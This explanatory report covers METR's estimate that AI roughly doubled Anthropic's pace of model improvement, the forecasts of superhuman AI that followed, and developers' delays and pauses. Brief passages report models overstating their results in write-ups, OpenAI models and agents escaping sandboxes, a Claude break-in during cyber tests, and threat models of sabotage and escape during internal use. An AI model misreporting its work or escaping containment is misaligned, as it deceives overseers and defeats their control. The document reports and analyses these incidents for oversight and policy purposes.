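In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), first author on METR's original time-horizon study, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. As a rough illustration, suppose output is proportional to code raised to the power of one third, and the rest of a researcher's work stays the same. Eight times the code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. The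 gain is smaller if AI writes wordier code than people did, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

Asking people directly is not much better. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools at work, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. There are good reasons to distrust these answers. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more now, but its newer data are very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

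### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measures the company's models rather than its code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was done. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to the company's models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

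The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of successive models over time, including models that Anthropic had never released, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller increase in pace also fits quite well.

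| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

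The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. As Lewis noted, such indexes have no natural unit. The same test results can therefore show hardly any acceleration or a near-tripling, depending on how the scale is stretched.

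METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

On their own, the published benchmark scores support "faster" much better than "twice as fast". METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that the public cannot see. Not everyone on the team agreed on a factor of two.

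### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from increasing its training computation faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is now going at twice the old pace, it would go at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on what caused the speed-up.

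*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about twice as fast. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing like it until late 2025. So each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, but the industry as a whole has not sped up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

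This is a serious objection, and METR's public evidence doesn't refute it. If correct, it would also help explain why the factor drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR did see evidence that AI is now the main cause, but Anthropic redacted it. Future models should help settle the matter. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's line should stay roughly straight from here, as OpenAI's did after its one change of slope. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper.

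Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That aim is reasonable, and many people worried about AI would share it, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

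### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests were saturated.

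The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

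This is why METR thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed this early-warning threshold, even though the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed it.

Her argument is that METR judges the pace to have doubled, mainly because of AI, and the policy requires little else. This argument has two weak points. First, the policy compares the present pace with the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time, and a faster baseline would give a smaller increase. Second, the policy concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR measured "well-specified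 tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade.

Some of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR's headline figure is a comparison with the past. Both could be right, because the same pace of progress gives a different figure under each comparison. If progress is 2 times as fast as it used to be, and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, the first comparison gives 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, and the second gives 2.

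Anthropic has since moved towards Cotra's view. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and within days it told them that it had. The remaining dispute is mostly about the date. Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.1, and a company that has set itself an early warning should not wait for a measurement that precise.

### Why a tenfold speed-up might only double progress

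Estimates of AI's effect on research vary from 1.4-fold to 12-fold, partly because some measure how much faster the models improve each year and others measure how much faster the researchers work. The second figure has to be much larger than the first.

Cotra explains the difference in steps. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each normally supplies half of it and computing power grows no faster than usual, then algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. But researchers can't improve algorithms by thinking alone. They also have to run experiments, which need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, a standard formula makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour. Put together, with *S* as the researchers' speed-up:

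pace of progress = ½ + ½√*S*

| Researchers work faster by | Algorithms improve faster by | Overall progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that 4 to 9 times as much labour would be needed. She then raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster and need still more help to keep up the new pace. She stresses how strange a tenfold speed-up would be. It would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person.

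In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate. METR treats the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation involves squaring, which magnifies any error. METR's main estimate of 1.9 implies that researchers are sped up about 8 times, before the allowance for harder ideas. The ends of its confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, imply 4 times and 21 times, and the estimate that includes all developers implies about 3 times. This range is so wide that almost any answer to the polls would have fallen within it.

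Anthropic staff have also made large claims before, including that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely if it means AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

METR's work gives another reason to doubt the figure of 10. By its reasoning in 2025, people at a laboratory with more than a tenfold speed-up would have largely stopped checking the AI's work. But METR found in October that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Either the speed-up is well below ten, or people are still directing the work at a pace that leaves them little time to understand it. The second possibility is more worrying, and the public evidence can't exclude it.

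### Other laboratories and outside tests

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. These figures cover tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all the work. But if researchers handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

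Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

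In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Google released several models that autumn, so things may have changed since the October statement. But that statement rested on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion, so it deserves more weight until Google publishes newer measurements. The October statement is also a reason not to read too much into Anthropic's code figures, since AI wrote most of the code at Google and the models improved no faster.

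Two outside studies tested research ability directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Because they already knew of the human method, the task tested their ability to carry out a known idea more than their ability to invent one.

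Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but Epoch AI's test and METR's November trial of designing evaluations showed the same pattern. AI can do much of the engineering in AI research but is much worse at finding a good idea or judging whether a result means anything. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic also lists "research taste" among the hardest parts for AI.

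Models can invent things. They have produced many new results in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, so a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. But in AI research, checking an idea can take days on thousands of chips, and the result may still be ambiguous.

### What one more generation would have to add

To automate AI research fully, the next model would have to choose worthwhile experiments, run them reliably and report honestly when they failed. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more reliable the next generation might be. Because success rates can't exceed 100%, the estimate assumes a steady rise in the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which METR also uses for time horizons. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. At that pace, it would reach 61% in another four months, about one generation,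 and 90% in about sixteen months, in early 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, and they cover tasks of a few hours rather than whole projects. But on this measure, full automation in the next generation would require progress faster than the trend. The estimate also leaves out any further speedup from AI doing more of the research. Anthropic's researchers told METR of significant "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training.

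Progress could accelerate further before AI research is fully automated. By the formula above, if researchers went from 9 times their old speed to 90 times, progress would rise from 2 times its old pace to about 5 times, with no extra chips. The shortage of chips for experiments would offset much of the researchers' speedup but not all of it. It would offset more if extra thinking is a poorer substitute for experiments than the formula assumes.

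Money could become a limit too. In the autumn, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. dprkay estimates that spending by users at the 90th percentile there doubled in five weeks of the summer to $7,500 a day, and that it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. Reinforcement learning may also already take up too much of the training computation for developers to double its share again.

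METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that the limits are far away or just found no evidence that they are near.

Human review of the AI's work is a different kind of bottleneck because a company can remove it at any time. If 88% of code changes need a person's attention, research can move only as fast as people can review those changes. A developer under pressure from competitors could let more changes through unread, which would immediately speed up its research without any improvement in the model.

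## What do forecasters and sceptics expect?

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier within weeks. The best-known forecasts now range from 2027 to 2050. Most of that spread is real disagreement, though some comes from people forecasting different events.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later stressed that 2027 was only their single most likely year and that their median dates were later.

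On 10 November 2026 the group moved back towards the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

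In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, which the group reads as implying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the group's August model, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

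The group then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
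| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and is the least convincing. The group kept only runs that were very unlikely under its own model, and it has not worked out why the model was wrong. When it also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later. The simpler methods avoid that problem, but they leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late.

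All of this depends on METR's estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3. In that case, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and there would be much less reason for the update.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind because of an argument, without using a model. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly do so in 2027.

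Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from struggling with high-school competition problems to solving famous open ones in about two years, largely through persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks the same habits lead to progress in AI research. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers had already worked out some of its main ideas, and a friend of his who works in AI believes someone could have invented it two years earlier.

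Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself, without more chips or data, fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

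Erdil's dates have also moved earlier. A previous podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. 2040 is much sooner than that, even allowing for differences in definition.

### What the larger panels expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments (see the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), reports a median date of 2050 for AGI. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

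Apart from its limit on cost, that standard is easier to meet than beating the top experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project thinks may happen before 2028. So the definitions do not explain the gap of more than twenty years. The timing may explain some of it, because LEAP asked its question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous maths problems, each with a million-dollar prize) and before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

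The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true. By the report's own grading, two of the ten forecasts it made a year earlier were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

### Chances per generation

These forecasts can be turned into rough chances for each new generation of models. Suppose the chance of an event by some date is *P*, developers release *n* generations before then, and each generation has the same chance *q* of being the one that brings it about. Then

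*q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

If a new generation comes out every six months, there will be two before 2028 and four before 2029. For later dates, the table shows the number of generations up to the middle of the year.

| Event and forecaster | Chance by the date | Generations | Chance per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (AI Futures Project) | 35 to 65% | 2 | 19 to 41% |
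| Superintelligence within a year (Christiano) | About 33% | 2 | 18% |
| AI more competent than any expert before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Over 50% | 4 | Over 16% |
| AI more competent than any expert before 2029 (Erdil) | 20% | 4 | 5% |
| Full automation by 2040 (Erdil) | 50% | 27 | 2.5% |
| AGI by 2050 (LEAP) | 50% | 47 | 1.5% |

Converting Sentinel's date into a probability per generation requires a guess about what the date means. If the group sees a 50% chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2028, the chance is about 16% per generation.

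The chance need not be the same for each generation, and it probably rises over time if AI is speeding up AI research. A 50% chance over two generations could mean 29% for each, or 10% for the next and 44% for the one after. An estimate for the very next model should therefore lean towards the lower end. The chance per generation also depends on how long a generation lasts. If a new one arrives every four months, the AI Futures Project's forecast gives 13 to 30% for each.

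The rows describe different events, so an average of them would be meaningless. They are also forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and none of these events is itself a catastrophe. Christiano, for example, estimates ability and catastrophe separately. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's one in three chance is for superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, and he gives a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

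A late date for AGI is also little comfort about misuse, which requires much less general ability.

### The case against an early date

Sceptics and their opponents agree on much of what current models lack. A language model normally doesn't keep learning while people use it, whereas a new employee learns from mistakes and is far more useful after six months than on the first day. Patel has argued for a year and a half that this limits how useful the models are, and he still calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. One of his readers, who uses AI every day at work, wrote that the progress Patel described was "not what I am seeing at all".

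Reliability is a related weakness. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October. Language models also learn about the physical world mostly from text and images, and they have had little practice acting in it. This could leave their abilities uneven. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, but robots that can do only simple jobs, such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

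AI's success in mathematics may also be a poor predictor of its success in other fields. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proofs but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and that they can find these by trying many ideas, without profound new theories.

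Patel's reply deals with theory better than with checking. Checking a training method is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof. Epoch AI's test in October was close to the work Patel has in mind, and the two models that had never seen the human method fell far short of it. Outside research, most jobs have no automatic check. Patel discussed this in June with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, under the heading "Why real-world tasks don't fit into RL [reinforcement learning] environments".

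The sceptics' last argument is that technology spreads slowly. In their podcast episode, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy in 2027, but a weak reason to doubt that the next model will be dangerous, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise.

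Kokotajlo accepts that today's models learn inefficiently, but expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research. The weaknesses sceptics list therefore matter most if they keep AI from doing that research. Choosing good experiments probably depends on learning from earlier ones, which favours the sceptics. But a company can get around this problem by training a new model every few months on what the last one got wrong.

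In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% sided with the sceptics, saying that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as Voss (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The survey is now dated, because developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and better tools. The researchers could be right about scaling alone and still be surprised by later progress.

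### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts, including his own, with about eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Developments they predicted would take six months usually took six to eighteen.

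| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
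| AI researchers, an AI solution to a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Most forecasters, effect on jobs and economic output by now | No large effect | No large effect by October 2026 |

The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. The 2054 estimate was the median from more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd was no better prepared, having put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%. The sceptics were much more accurate about the economy, where the large effects some people expected have not yet appeared.

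Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he treated test scores as though they rose at a steady rate. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% may soon reach 20%.

Cotra's "bioanchors" model, a much older forecast from 2020, erred on a similar point. It used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when developers would be able to afford enough computation for transformative AI. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the model's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But it projected that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was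 about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) makes the optimists look worse. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September, only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Amodei had wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, though at his own company the share passed 80% by May 2026. The Ledger picks "the loudest" predictions and counts near misses as misses, so a bad score is unsurprising. Musk's prediction was wrong by any standard, while Amodei's was wrong mostly about the date and how widely it applied.

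*AI 2027* has done fairly well for a forecast that many people thought absurdly fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on its numerical predictions at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that to about 75% in July. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate of the boost AI gave to research was then only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. They replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

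By November the group said that the boost to research had moved five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier the boost had been a sixth of its predicted value, so it is either growing extremely fast or very hard to measure. METR's wide range suggests that some of the change is measurement error.

The group has also changed its methods. It once used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon that would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to track how much AI speeds programmers up. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up and works out how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made programmers 3 times as fast, the remainder would be 2. If that doubled every six months, it would reach 8 after a year, and programmers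 would be 9 times as fast. The speed-up is closer to what the group wants to predict, but measuring it relies on staff judging their own productivity, which METR has found people do badly.

Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a forecast but called it unlikely to come true. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt likewise thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would require a large break from the trend. METR's November report may be the first sign of such a break.

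### Who has a reason to be wrong?

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, looked at five groups of forecasters. In recent years, all five had shortened their estimates of the time until AGI. None of the groups seemed especially reliable, and each has its own reasons to err.

Developers gain customers and investors by promising powerful products, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that *The Economist* suspects a marketing motive behind some of the boldest predictions. Developers also have a motive to understate their models' abilities when a high estimate would trigger costly safeguards or new laws, as Anthropic's public and private statements about its acceleration showed. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, and his employer would lose from one, though nothing suggests that his view depends on his job.

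People who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to become AI forecasters, and the AI Futures Project argues for slowing development in the same post as its forecast. Both are reasons to check its reasoning, though the group also publishes its numbers and grades its own forecasts, which most of its critics do not. Superforecasters built their reputations largely on geopolitics, where predicting little change is usually wise, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

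A survey's wording can also bias the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 already came close to AGI, which could make fast progress seem normal. If that influenced the panel's later answers about AGI, the effect was not overwhelming, since the median answer was still 2050.

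The November forecasts also share much of their evidence. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all cite METR's work at Anthropic, and Patel and Christiano both point to mathematics. Developers publicise the problems their models solve more than the ones they don't, a selection bias that Patel discussed with the mathematician Terence Tao. Three forecasters who revise their forecasts in the same direction after reading the same report provide much less confirmation than three who reach the same date independently. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, all three forecasts are likely to be too early.

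## How do developers decide whether to train and release the next model?

Developers have to decide whether to train and release the next model before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Anthropic's recent decisions are the best documented. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei described several times the company had held models back, and critics responded within days.

### Where a developer can stop

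A developer can stop before pretraining, before its staff use the finished model, or before its customers do. Stopping earlier prevents more kinds of harm, but the developer then knows less about the model.

| Stop before | What the developer knows about the model | What the stop prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Only forecasts | Every danger from the new model, including theft of its weights | Harm from existing models and from rivals' models |
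| Internal use | Test results | Sabotage or escape during ordinary work, and faster research on the next model | Theft, and accidents during testing |
| Release | Test results and the staff's experience | Misuse by the public | Theft, sabotage and escape |

A developer can also allow some internal uses and forbid others, for example by keeping a new model out of research on its successor.

### What Anthropic held back

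Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

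*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two other decisions, both about models that already existed. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. It also paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

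Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives staff a chance to find faults in a model before it is used to help build the next one, but two weeks is not long for that. METR had about two weeks with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins during cyber tests.

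The company is also reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are now joining them from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI has twice paused training after its AI systems escaped a sandbox. In August, it paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training again about a month later, after its agents escaped. According to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect on safety, because a pause makes a model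 safer only if the developer fixes the right things during it.

Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more formal proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

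*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Without a number and someone to check it, the proposal only states what OpenAI would accept if others did too.

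### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Each week of delay would then postpone them by 8 to 12 hours. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models during the delay, and the January run will benefit from whatever they find.

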